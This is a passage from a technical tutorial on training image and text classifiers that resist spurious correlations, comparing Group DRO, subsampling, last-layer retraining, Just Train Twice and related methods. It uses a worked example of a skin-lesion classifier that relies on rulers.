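In 2019, Group DRO beat reweighting on all three data sets. The evidence is weakest for the image data sets. On CelebA the gap is 5.6 points, and the two results have standard errors of 2.8 and 2.3 points. The Group DRO results were also chosen from eight runs per image data set, and the reweighting results from three. The 12.9-point gap on MultiNLI is too large to attribute to chance or tuning.

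In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues found that the gap on the image data sets had nearly disappeared. Group DRO led reweighting by 2.6 points on CelebA and trailed it by half a point on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, reweighting reached 72.0%, subsampling 71.8% and Group DRO 69.9%. The differences between the three methods were statistically significant only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues fixed the step size for Group DRO's group weights at 0.1, so more tuning might have improved its results slightly.

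ERM's results changed most between the two studies, improving by 32 points on CelebA. The later study also searched over learning rates and batch sizes. A published gain over ERM therefore depends heavily on how much effort went into tuning ERM.

MultiNLI remains the exception, with Group DRO 8.4 points ahead of the next-best method in 2021. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this is because the misleading negation words appear in only about 7% of the training examples, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Balancing the groups then discards a lot of data, or forces early stopping, to remove a fairly mild correlation, whereas Group DRO can shift its weights by smaller amounts. The clinic's rulers look more like the backgrounds in Waterbirds, since 90% of cancers have one and the ruler alone lowers the loss by 45%. The much weaker ruler correlation in the 2020 ISIC data may be closer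 to MultiNLI.

Idrissi and colleagues also tested the methods with weak weight decay and no early stopping. Averaged over four data sets, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 12 for reweighting and 10.3 for Group DRO. Subsampling was also the fastest, at a median of 5 minutes per epoch compared with 33 for reweighting and 39 for Group DRO, and they recommend trying it first. For the clinic, a subsampled run would be a quick baseline before the longer search that Group DRO needs.

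Subsampling does surprisingly well given how little data it keeps (224 of 4,795 images on Waterbirds). Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these benchmarks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the extra images.

### Last-layer retraining

A network that relies on the ruler may still have learned what melanomas look like. Its final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features, and the weight on the ruler features may be too large. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found evidence of this on Waterbirds. An ERM network trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, but it reached 93.7% on birds against a plain gray background. This was close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on such pictures.

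Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), gives the features new weights. (Despite the name, it does not reweight the images.) It works as follows:

1. Train the network with ERM on the ordinary training set. This step needs no artifact labels.
2. Label the artifact in a separate set of images that the network has not seen.
3. Build a balanced set by keeping every image from the smallest group and drawing the same number from each other group.
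4. Run the balanced images through the network and record the features $f(x)$ that enter the final layer.
5. Discard the old final layer and fit a logistic regression to these features.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new random draws, ten times in all, and average the resulting weights.

With classes coded as $\tilde y = \pm 1$ and $n$ balanced images, the fifth step minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-\tilde y_i (v \cdot f(x_i) + b)}\big) + \gamma \|v\|_1$$

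Here $v$ and $b$ are the new weights and offset. The last term is an $\ell_1$ penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, with strength $\gamma$. It sets many weights to exactly zero, which drops features that do not help. The penalty is important because the balanced set is small. If the clinic holds out 20 malignant lesions without a ruler, the set has 80 images, while a ResNet50 produces 2,048 features per image.

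Kirichenko and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ on half of the held-out images, then refitted on all of them with the best value. With only 20 lesions in the rarest group, the clinic's choice of $\gamma$ would depend on about ten of them, so cross-validation would be safer.

Averaging over several draws uses more of the held-out data. If the clinic holds out 20% of each group, ten draws would cover about 125 of the 180 held-out benign lesions with a ruler, while one draw would cover 20. But every draw contains the same 20 malignant lesions without a ruler, so averaging does not reduce the noise from that group. The result is still a single linear layer, since averaging the weights of linear classifiers gives the same scores as averaging their outputs.

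Kirichenko and colleagues report the following worst-group accuracies. The Group DRO figures are published ones, mostly from the 2019 experiments above.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

This approach gets results close to Group DRO's with far less tuning, since $\gamma$ is the only new setting. It also needs fewer labels. Labeling 2,000 held-out images would take the clinic under six hours, compared with 28 hours for all 10,000.

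The comparison is not quite even, however, because group DRO used the validation images only to choose settings, while last-layer retraining also trained on them. This is an advantage on Waterbirds, where the more balanced validation set has about 140 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set.

### Why the final layer needs new images

Refitting the final layer on the training images would be simpler, but it may not reduce the reliance on rulers much, because the network has already memorized many of those images. Suppose that for a malignant lesion photographed without a ruler, the missing ruler contributes −3 to the malignancy score, the lesion's appearance +1, and features the network learned by memorizing this photograph +4. The total is +2, so the classification is correct and this image has little effect on the ruler's weight in the logistic regression. Without the memorized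 features, a new lesion of the same kind scores −2, and classifying it correctly requires a smaller weight on the ruler or a larger one on the lesion's appearance.

Nguyen and colleagues saw signs of this when they projected the features of a Waterbirds network onto two dimensions. The minority groups were easier to tell apart from the majority groups in unseen images than in the training images.

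Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, measured the effect directly. They kept one network's features fixed and refitted the final layer on group-balanced data from either the training or the validation set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with validation images. On CelebA, it was 87.6% and 89.4%. (Their network came from a method that trains for stable performance across inferred groups, so the size of the gap could differ for an ERM network.)

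The Waterbirds gap probably exaggerates the benefit of unseen images, because the validation set also has more waterbirds on land. CelebA is a cleaner test because its validation set has fewer than 200 blond men, compared with 1,387 in its training set, and the unseen images still gave the better result. The advantage is small there, and Wang and colleagues found in a controlled data set that it shrinks as the smallest training group grows. The clinic has 100 malignant lesions without a ruler, so it is much closer to the Waterbirds case.

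Kirichenko and colleagues also insist on subsampling to build the balanced set. They cite Idrissi and colleagues to argue that sampling groups equally often does not produce a robust classifier. The cited results support a weaker claim, since equal sampling did almost as well as subsampling when regularization was strong enough. Wang and colleagues reached their 92.5% without discarding any held-out images. They weighted the groups equally in the loss and added an $\ell_2$ penalty, choosing its strength by five-fold cross-validation. The clinic has few images to spare, so it may prefer this version.

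A team that cannot set aside a separate held-out set can split the training set. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained the network with ERM on 70% of the training images and refitted the final layer with Group DRO on the other 30%. This leaves the validation set for choosing settings. If the training set contained 50 malignant lesions without a ruler, the split would leave 35 for learning features and 15 for the final layer.

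### How much depends on the features

If ERM already learns good features, methods that train the whole network differently should gain little over ERM once each has a refitted final layer. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the follow-up study *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov et al., 2022) found that ERM's features are highly competitive with those learned by specialized methods such as Group DRO.

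Experiments by Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained networks on Waterbirds with four variants of their method, and worst-group accuracy differed by up to 12.2 points between variants. After they refitted each network's final layer on balanced data, the largest difference was 1.3 points, about the size of the variation between random seeds. On CivilComments, refitting reduced the largest difference from 10.0 points to 0.3.

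A network with poor worst-group accuracy may still have good features, so it makes sense to choose the stopping epoch by refitting the final layer for several saved epochs and comparing the results. On CelebA, Wang and colleagues got 86.9% from a single saved network and between 89.3% and 89.9% by choosing among several after refitting. But they fitted the final layers and ranked the networks on the same validation images. With 20 images in the rarest group, the clinic could easily pick the network that overfits those images most, so it should rank the networks by cross-validated accuracy instead.

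Refitting the final layer cannot recover information that the features lack. Kirichenko and colleagues took an ImageNet network that tends to classify objects by texture instead of shape and refitted its final layer on images with the original textures removed. This raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The same limit could apply to skin lesions. The ordinary photographs used for pretraining include many birds, but networks probably have to learn the signs of melanoma from the clinic's own 1,000 malignant images.

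## Up-weighting misclassified examples when no artifact labels exist

Group DRO, reweighting and subsampling require an artifact label for every training image, and last-layer retraining requires one for every held-out image. Even without these labels, a network's mistakes can roughly identify the minority groups, because a network that relies on rulers tends to misclassify images in which the usual link between ruler and diagnosis doesn't hold. Several methods use those mistakes to train a second network, or only a second final layer.

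### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the mistakes in the most direct way:

1. Train a first network with ERM for $T$ epochs, few enough that it does not fit every image.
2. Run it on the training images and collect the ones it misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set with $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ copies of each image in $E$ and one copy of every other image.
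4. Train a second network on this set with ERM, and use only this one.

The second network therefore minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

A factor of 1 gives ordinary ERM. Both networks share an architecture, learning rate and weight decay. These are the settings that Liu and colleagues chose:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
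|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage epochs $T$ | 60 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Up-weighting factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ | 100 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| Weight decay | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

Sixty epochs on Waterbirds is less training than it sounds, because the dataset is small and the learning rate was only 0.00001. It is about 4,500 training steps, compared with 1,270 for the single epoch on CelebA. With batches of 128, the clinic would reach 1,270 steps after about 16 epochs and 4,500 after about 58, so it could search between those two values.

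### Why the first network has to be weak

If the first network fits every training image, its error set is empty, so no examples are up-weighted and the second run repeats the first. Standard training normally leads to this, but early stopping or strong weight decay prevents it.

Stopping early works because networks tend to learn the shortcut first. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tracked the training loss on images that fit a misleading correlation and on images that contradict it. The first loss quickly fell to near zero, while the second rose before it fell. They also found that a correlation did harm only if the misleading feature was easier to learn than the right one. The digits' colors misled networks trained to name the digits, but the digits' shapes did not mislead networks trained to name the colors. So if rulers were harder to recognize than melanomas,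 the error set would carry little information about rulers.

The first network can also be undertrained. Suppose the clinic stops training while the network still classifies every lesion as benign. The error set is then all 1,000 malignant images, 900 of which have a ruler. Repeating them changes only the balance between the classes, so the odds ratio between ruler and malignancy stays at 81. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied the first network's training length $T$ from 20 to 100 epochs. Worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and dropped on either side.

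### The error set in the ruler data

Suppose the clinic's first network makes 366 mistakes, spread over the groups as follows. The last column gives each group's share of the second training set if the factor is 50.

| Group | Images | Misclassified | Share of group | Share of error set | Share after up-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no ruler | 8,100 | 81 | 1% | 22.1% | 43.2% |
| Benign, ruler | 900 | 180 | 20% | 49.2% | 34.8% |
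| Malignant, no ruler | 100 | 60 | 60% | 16.4% | 10.9% |
| Malignant, ruler | 900 | 45 | 5% | 12.3% | 11.1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 366 | 3.7% | 100% | 100% |

The two minority groups make up 10% of the training images and 66% of the error set. The error set contains 60% of the malignant lesions without a ruler (recall), and these lesions make up 16.4% of the error set (precision).

The up-weighting factor determines how predictive the ruler remains. The odds ratio falls from 81 to 3.2 with a factor of 20 and to 1.3 with a factor of 50. It reaches 1 at a factor of about 67 and falls to 0.76 at 100, where a ruler is weak evidence that a lesion is benign.

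The right factor also depends on how closely the error set matches the set of minority images. If the first network followed the ruler rule exactly, it would misclassify all 1,000 minority images and nothing else. A factor of 9 would then bring the odds ratio to 1. A factor of 50 would make the odds of malignancy 31 times higher without a ruler than with one, and the second network could learn the opposite shortcut. The clinic cannot tell how closely the two sets match without knowing which images contain rulers.

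### The 2021 results

Liu and colleagues compared Just Train Twice with ERM, two other methods that train without artifact labels, and Group DRO, which trains with them. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
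| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. That gap depends on the ERM baseline, and Just Train Twice would be only one or two points ahead of the more heavily tuned ERM runs of Idrissi and colleagues on the image data sets. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the classes alone does about as well as Group DRO on CivilComments.

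They then used the true group labels to see what the error sets contained. The figures below are for the group on which ERM did worst.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.5% | 94.7% | 67.1% | 96.9% |
| Precision | 19.1% | 9.4% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| Share of training data | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Each error set captures a large share of the worst group's examples, but most of the examples in it come from other groups. On CelebA, about three quarters of the error set are blond women, who fit the usual pairing of hair color and gender. The network misclassifies them because blond hair is rare in the data, so much of the method's effect on CelebA is probably class balancing.

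The mix of groups in the error set affects worst-group accuracy. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the Waterbirds error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Up-weighting exactly the minority groups, using the true group labels, gave only 75.9%. But when they replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy was 86.0%. The error set seems to work as a crude set of group weights, and the choice of images within each group matters little.

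CVaR DRO (conditional value at risk) also concentrates on images with high loss, but it chooses them again at every step. It minimizes the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the training images, which is a form of DRO that guards against every nearby distribution. On Waterbirds, the share of these images that were waterbirds on land varied between 1% and 10% during training, compared with a steady 19% in the error set of Just Train Twice. Updating the error set during the second stage of Just Train Twice also hurt worst-group accuracy, which was 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs and 77.1% with one every 10.

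### A biased companion, clusters and smooth weights

Learning from Failure trains its two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that exaggerates whatever it learns early. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the loss is

$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

Its gradient is $p^q$ times that of cross-entropy. With $q = 0.5$, an image with $p = 0.9$ keeps 95% of its usual influence and one with $p = 0.1$ keeps 32%, so the network has little reason to learn the exceptions. The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each image weighted by

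$$\frac{\ell_{\text{biased}}}{\ell_{\text{biased}} + \ell_{\text{second}}}$$

Suppose the companion can detect only rulers. If its loss on a malignant lesion without a ruler is 4.41 and the second network's loss is 0.5, the example's weight is 0.90. For a benign lesion without a ruler, the companion's loss is 0.012 and the second network's is 0.1, so the weight is 0.11. Neither network needs early stopping, but the second network's training depends on two models that keep changing.

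Nam, Cha and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose colors matched the digit in 99.5% of the training images. On test images without that link, the method reached 63.4% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for ERM and 59.7% for Group DRO. It did less well in the table above, where it barely beat ERM on CivilComments.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that looks for groups in the network's features instead of its errors. It trains a network with ERM, clusters the features of the images in each class, and runs Group DRO with the clusters as groups. The reasoning is that a network cannot treat two kinds of image differently if their features are the same, so a large accuracy gap between malignant lesions with and without a ruler implies that the features separate them to some extent. In a skin lesion classifier, benign images with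 a colored patch formed their own region of feature space, although the labels did not include patches.

Standard clustering methods often missed small clusters even when they were well separated, so Sohoni and colleagues first split the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and then filtered out the spurious ones. Across four image tasks, GEORGE cut the error on the worst subclass by an average of 22%, compared with 51% for Group DRO with the true labels. Clusters have a practical advantage over an error set, because the clinic can look at 20 images from each cluster and see whether one consists mostly of images with rulers.

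Automatic feature reweighting applies the idea of Just Train Twice to the final layer alone. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, keep the features of an ERM network and refit its last layer on images held out from the first stage. Image $i$ has a weight proportional to

$$\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct class and $\beta_{y}$ is one divided by the number of held-out images in class $y$. With $\gamma = 0$ this is plain class balancing. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an image with $p = 0.05$ counts about 52 times as much as one with $p = 0.95$ in the same class, and in one of their examples the four groups ended up with 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the weight. Since the network has not seen the held-out images, it still makes mistakes on them after fitting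 its own training set perfectly. This removes the need for a weak first network.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, replace the error set with an estimate of how unsure the network is. They retrain the final layer so that it outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes, and define the uncertainty as

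$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k} (e_k + 1)}$$

With two classes, the uncertainty $u$ is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when there are 18 units of evidence for one class and none for the other. The method then refits the final layer a second time, drawing the classes equally often. Images that the first version classified correctly have a weight of 1, and misclassified images have a weight of $u$.

Ye and colleagues describe this as up-weighting the misclassified images. But in their formula $u$ cannot exceed 1, so a mistake never counts more than a correct prediction, and a confident mistake counts much less. This gives some protection against wrong diagnoses in the training labels. It also gives little weight to a cancer without a ruler that the network confidently classifies as benign, which is the kind of error the clinic most needs to correct.

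The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA without using artifact labels, even to choose settings. However, the Waterbirds result depended partly on the labels used to build the validation set. Ye and colleagues fitted the final layer on half of that set, in which each class is split equally between land and water, so sampling the classes equally also balances the groups. A class-balanced sample of the clinic's own images would keep the odds ratio of 81. CelebA is the fairer test, because only 6% of the blond people in its validation set are men. On CelebA, the method scored about four points below last-layer retraining with group labels.

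They also report 73.6% on chest X-rays from CheXpert, against 60.4% for Just Train Twice, with groups defined by race and gender. The test set has only 54 scans with no finding, about nine for each of six groups, so one scan can change a group's accuracy by 11 points.

ProME (Wang et al., 2026) infers groups during training. Each image's margin is its cosine similarity to its own class's prototype (mean feature vector) minus its similarity to the other class's prototype. Images that contradict the shortcut should have low margins. The method splits the training set at the median margin and continues training with penalties that push the network to do equally well on both halves. It then refits the last layer on group-labeled validation images.

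A median split does not isolate small minority groups well. In the ruler data, a perfect ranking would put all 1,000 minority images in the lower half, but they would make up only 20% of the images there. The 100 malignant lesions without a ruler would make up 2%.

ProME's final results were strong, with 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, but the inferred halves may have contributed little to them. In separate runs on Waterbirds, Wang and colleagues removed the penalties so that the split no longer affected training. Worst-group accuracy after refitting was 90.7% without the penalties and 90.3% with them. As with their other variants, most of the gain appears to come from refitting the last layer with group labels.

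### Whether the methods really need no group labels

Most of these methods need artifact labels for validation but not for the training images. Liu and colleagues say this about their own method in the slides for their conference talk. The table groups the methods by what they use the labels for. The figures come from different studies with different amounts of tuning, so small differences between them mean little.

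| Method | Use of artifact labels | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | None | 76.2 | 52.4 |
| XRM with Group DRO | None | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| Evidential alignment | None, but see above | 92.2 | 84.4 |
| Learning from Failure | Choosing settings | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | Choosing settings | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Choosing settings | 90.4 | 82.0 |
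| Last-layer retraining | Fitting the final layer and choosing settings | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| ProME | Fitting the final layer and choosing settings | 93.1 | 89.3 |

Both methods rely on group labels to choose their settings. When Liu and colleagues repeated their search and picked the settings with the best average validation accuracy instead of the best worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, and Learning from Failure's fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. All four figures are below ERM's. Ye and colleagues nevertheless list Learning from Failure among the methods that use no group labels, with the 78.0% and 77.2% that Liu and colleagues obtained by tuning on worst-group accuracy.

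XRM is the strongest evidence that group labels can be unnecessary. It infers groups from the mistakes that networks make on images they did not train on, then runs Group DRO with those groups. In figures that Wang and colleagues collected, it matches Group DRO with true group labels on CelebA and comes within about three points of it on Waterbirds.

Choosing settings can require few labels. Just Train Twice kept a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to 119 images, of which about 13 would be waterbirds on land. With half as many images, accuracy fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set was enough. For the clinic, 130 malignant and 130 benign images would include about 13 from each minority group and take around 45 minutes to label. At 80% accuracy, 13 images give a standard error of 11 points, which is small enough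 to rule out a collapse in accuracy but too large to distinguish between two good settings.

If a clinic is willing to label more images, last-layer retraining is a better use of the labels than Just Train Twice. It beat Just Train Twice by about six points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and seven on CelebA, and it trains only one full network. Just Train Twice makes most sense when there are too few labeled images to fit a final layer.

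### When the mistakes are hard or mislabeled images

A network also misclassifies images for reasons unrelated to the artifact. In the worked example, 126 of the 366 mistakes are benign lesions without a ruler or malignant lesions with one, which the ruler cannot explain. Some will be rare-class images worth repeating, like the waterbirds on water. Others will be blurred photographs, early melanomas that look like moles, or wrong diagnoses. Sohoni and colleagues point out that more weight can help a subclass that is rare, but cannot fix one whose images closely resemble another class.

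Wrong diagnoses are worse. Networks tend to learn randomly labeled images late, as they do the exceptions to a shortcut, so an early-stopped network's predictions disagree with the labels of both. If 40 of the 366 images had wrong diagnoses, up-weighting them by a factor of 50 would make them count as 2,000 wrong training examples, compared with 3,040 for all the malignant lesions without a ruler.

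The error set is small enough to check by hand. Marking which of the 366 images contain a ruler takes about an hour and shows whether the mistakes are related to the ruler. In the example, 43% of the misclassified malignant lesions have a ruler, compared with 90% of all malignant lesions. If the two shares were close, the network would be failing for some other reason, and repeating the misclassified images in training would do little to reduce its reliance on the ruler. A dermatologist can then review the diagnoses, starting with the 126 images whose errors the ruler does not explain.

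## Training when artifact labels are noisy or incomplete

Every method that balances groups depends on the artifact labels, and a wrong label, which is almost certain to occur, puts an image in the wrong group. If two people's ruler labels have a kappa of 0.70, as in the earlier example, and their mistakes are independent, each person mislabels about 5% of the images. A detector may make more mistakes, especially on images from another hospital.

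### How wrong labels dilute the minority groups

Suppose the ruler label is wrong on a fixed share of the clinic's images, whatever the diagnosis. At the 5% error rate of the earlier detector example, only 95 of the 140 images labeled "malignant without ruler" actually lack a ruler. At 10%, the group has 180 images, and half of them contain a ruler. The table also shows the result of balancing the four labeled groups. With correct labels, each true minority group would supply 25% of the balanced data, and the odds ratio between ruler and malignancy would be 1.

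| Error rate | Labeled "malignant without ruler" | Really without a ruler | Each true minority group's share after balancing | Odds ratio after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 (100%) | 25.0% | 1 |
| 5% | 140 | 95 (68%) | 17.1% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 180 | 90 (50%) | 12.8% | 8.4 |
| 20% | 260 | 80 (31%) | 8.4% | 24.8 |
| 50% | 500 | 50 (10%) | 5.0% | 81 |

The clinic has 900 malignant lesions with a ruler and 100 without. At a 10% error rate, 90 cancers with a ruler move into the smaller group and 10 cancers without one move into the larger group. Half of the images in the smaller group then have the wrong ruler label, compared with about 1% in the larger group.

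In general, if a minority group makes up a share $r$ of its class and the error rate is $p$, the fraction of the labeled group that belongs there is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,r}{(1-p)\,r + p\,(1-r)}$$

This equals one half when $p = r$. For a given error rate, the dilution therefore depends on the group's share of its class, not on its number of images. The 900 benign lesions with a ruler are also 10% of their class, so a 10% error rate dilutes them just as badly, and only 810 of the 1,620 images assigned to the group belong there. In the CheXpert data, scans with a collapsed lung and no device are only 4% of their class, so a 4% error rate would make half of the images assigned to that group wrong.

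### What the dilution does to each method

With 10% of the labels wrong, subsampling keeps 180 images per group instead of 100. The training set grows from 400 images to 720 but contains only about 92 cancers without a ruler. With reweighting, the same errors reduce the weight on the group labeled "malignant without ruler" from 25 to 13.9, and 90 cancers with a ruler get that weight instead of 2.8.

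Group DRO can offset part of the dilution by raising a group's weight further, but the loss it measures is misleading. Suppose half of the cancers labeled as having no ruler actually have one. If, late in training, this labeled group has a mean loss of 0.3 and the cancers with a ruler have a loss of 0.05, the cancers without a ruler have a loss of 0.55. Group DRO uses 0.3 for the whole group, so it may shift weight to another group too early. The group-size adjustment also shrinks, because the group looks larger than it is. With $C = 2$, it would be 0.149 instead of 0.2.

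Label errors dilute the balanced set for last-layer retraining in the same proportion, but this set is much easier to correct. If the clinic holds out 20 cancers without a ruler and 180 with one, a 10% error rate puts about 36 images in the group labeled as cancers without a ruler. One person can check those in six minutes.

### How fast accuracy falls as the labels get worse

In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) worked out how random errors in artifact labels affect a simplified last layer, a linear classifier fitted with squared loss and unlimited data. They assume that each group's features form a symmetric cloud, that all the clouds have the same shape, that the two classes are equally common, and that the direction separating the classes is unrelated to the direction separating images with and without the artifact.

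Under these conditions, subsampling and reweighting produce the same classifier at every error rate. Worst-group accuracy falls steadily as the error rate rises, and at 50% it equals ERM's. The proof shows that balancing with wrong labels has the same effect as ERM on correctly labeled data with a different minority share. The fourth column of the table above lists that share for the ruler data.

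Let $\pi$ be the share of the data in each minority group, $d$ the distance between the classes and $a$ the distance between images with and without the artifact, both in standard deviations. The worst-group accuracy of ERM is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d^2 - c\,a^2}{2\sqrt{d^2 + c^2 a^2}}\right), \qquad c = \frac{1 - 4\pi}{1 + 2\pi(1-2\pi)\,a^2}$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function, if the clouds are normal. The number $c$ measures how strongly the classifier relies on the artifact, and it is zero when all four groups are equally large. With $d = 3$ and $a = 4$, so that rulers are easier to detect than cancer, the formula gives 93.3% with correct labels, 90.5% with 5% of labels wrong, 87.8% with 10% wrong and 82.0% with 20% wrong. Without any balancing across rulers it gives 71.7%. Even poor labels are better than none in this model.

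Stromberg and colleagues then tested last-layer retraining on real data. They flipped a share of the artifact labels at random in half of each validation set, refitted the final layer on that half, and chose the settings on the other half, which kept its correct labels. The table gives worst-group accuracies for three data sets. The colored digits are handwritten numerals whose color usually matches their class.

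| Worst-group accuracy (%) | 0% wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | | | | |
| Subsampling | 86.1 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 78.8 |
| Reweighting | 86.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 |
| RAD (no artifact labels in training) | 83.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| **MultiNLI** | | | | |
| Subsampling | 73.2 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Reweighting | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 65.9 |
| RAD | 68.5 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
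| **Colored digits** | | | | |
| Subsampling | 95.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 93.2 |
| Reweighting | 95.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 93.1 |
| RAD | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

Label errors do the most harm on MultiNLI. Refitting the layer without any balancing gives 65.5% there, so artifact labels with a 10% error rate provide almost no benefit. Only 2% of entailments contain a negation word, so by the dilution formula, about five sixths of the entailments labeled as containing one at that error rate don't.

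Errors in the background labels had almost no effect on Waterbirds because its validation set splits each class equally between land and water, and random flips keep that split equal. A clinic that refits on its own skewed data cannot expect the same robustness to label errors.

Subsampling also varied more from run to run than reweighting on most of the data sets, enough to matter for the comparison. On CelebA with 10% of labels wrong, a separate set of subsampling runs in the same paper averaged 76.4%, compared with the 83.0% above. Averaging the weights over ten random subsets, as Kirichenko and colleagues do, raised this to 79.2% but did not stop the decline.

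### Finding the minority groups without labels

RAD, short for regularized annotation of domains, is the alternative that Stromberg and colleagues propose. It resembles Just Train Twice, but both of its stages use only the last layer:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the features with a very strong $\ell_1$ penalty, so that only a few features keep nonzero weights. On unbalanced data these tend to be the misleading ones.
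2. Mark every image that this classifier gets wrong as a minority image.
3. Fit a second linear classifier to all the images, multiplying the loss of the marked ones by a constant factor.

Replacing the penalty in the first step with an $\ell_2$ penalty, which shrinks all the weights without removing any, lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 83.5% to 68.4%.

According to the abstract, RAD beats methods that use artifact labels once 5% of those labels are wrong, but the detailed results are more mixed. At 5%, RAD beats reweighting but loses to subsampling on CelebA, while on MultiNLI it beats subsampling but loses to reweighting. At 10%, RAD beats both methods on CelebA and MultiNLI, and all three perform about equally on the colored digits.

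These crossovers are easier to apply to other data when expressed as the share of a labeled minority group that is mislabeled. For the colored digits, a 10% error rate means that half of each labeled minority group is mislabeled. In CelebA, about 45% of the group labeled "blond men" is mislabeled at a 5% error rate, and 63% at 10%. On MultiNLI, RAD overtakes both methods only after more than two thirds of the smallest group is mislabeled. As a rough rule, artifact labels are worth using in training until about half of the smallest labeled group is mislabeled.

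RAD still needs correct artifact labels to choose its two penalties and its up-weighting factor. In these experiments, as many images had correct labels as were used for refitting, so a clinic with that many good labels could fit the final layer directly on the labeled images.

RAD could also fail on the ruler data because exactly half of the lesions with a ruler are malignant. A ruler-only classifier that has to keep its weights small would give these lesions a probability of malignancy just under 50%, and so would classify every image as benign. It would then mark every malignant image, as an undertrained first network does in Just Train Twice, and the ruler would stay as predictive as before. Balancing the classes before the first step solves this, because the classifier then follows the ruler rule and marks only the minority images.

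### Errors that are not random

Real labels are rarely wrong at random. Sagawa and colleagues tested one kind of systematic error in an appendix to their 2019 study. They trained Group DRO on CelebA without labels for gender, which is spuriously correlated with hair color. They defined the groups using a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and four irrelevant ones (eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face). These five attributes and the two hair colors make 64 groups.

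Group DRO with the substitute labels reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy over the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for Group DRO with gender labels and 37.8% for ERM at the same weight decay. The substitute labels kept much of the benefit, but the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from their imperfection and how much from splitting the data into 64 groups. If the clinic's records show which examination room each photograph came from, and one room has the rulers, the room could serve as a similar substitute.

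Nadir and colleagues tested their method, SpurCon, with corrupted versions of real ruler labels on the 2020 ISIC images. SpurCon labels each image by its nearest prototype, then trains a small network to give similar features to images that differ only in the ruler. The researchers flipped the same share of labels in every group, either among the 40 expert labels used to build the prototypes or among SpurCon's estimated labels.

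| Worst-group accuracy (%) | No added errors | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 40 expert labels | 65.0 | 64.0 | 58.9 |
| Errors in the estimated labels | 65.0 | 60.8 | 54.7 |

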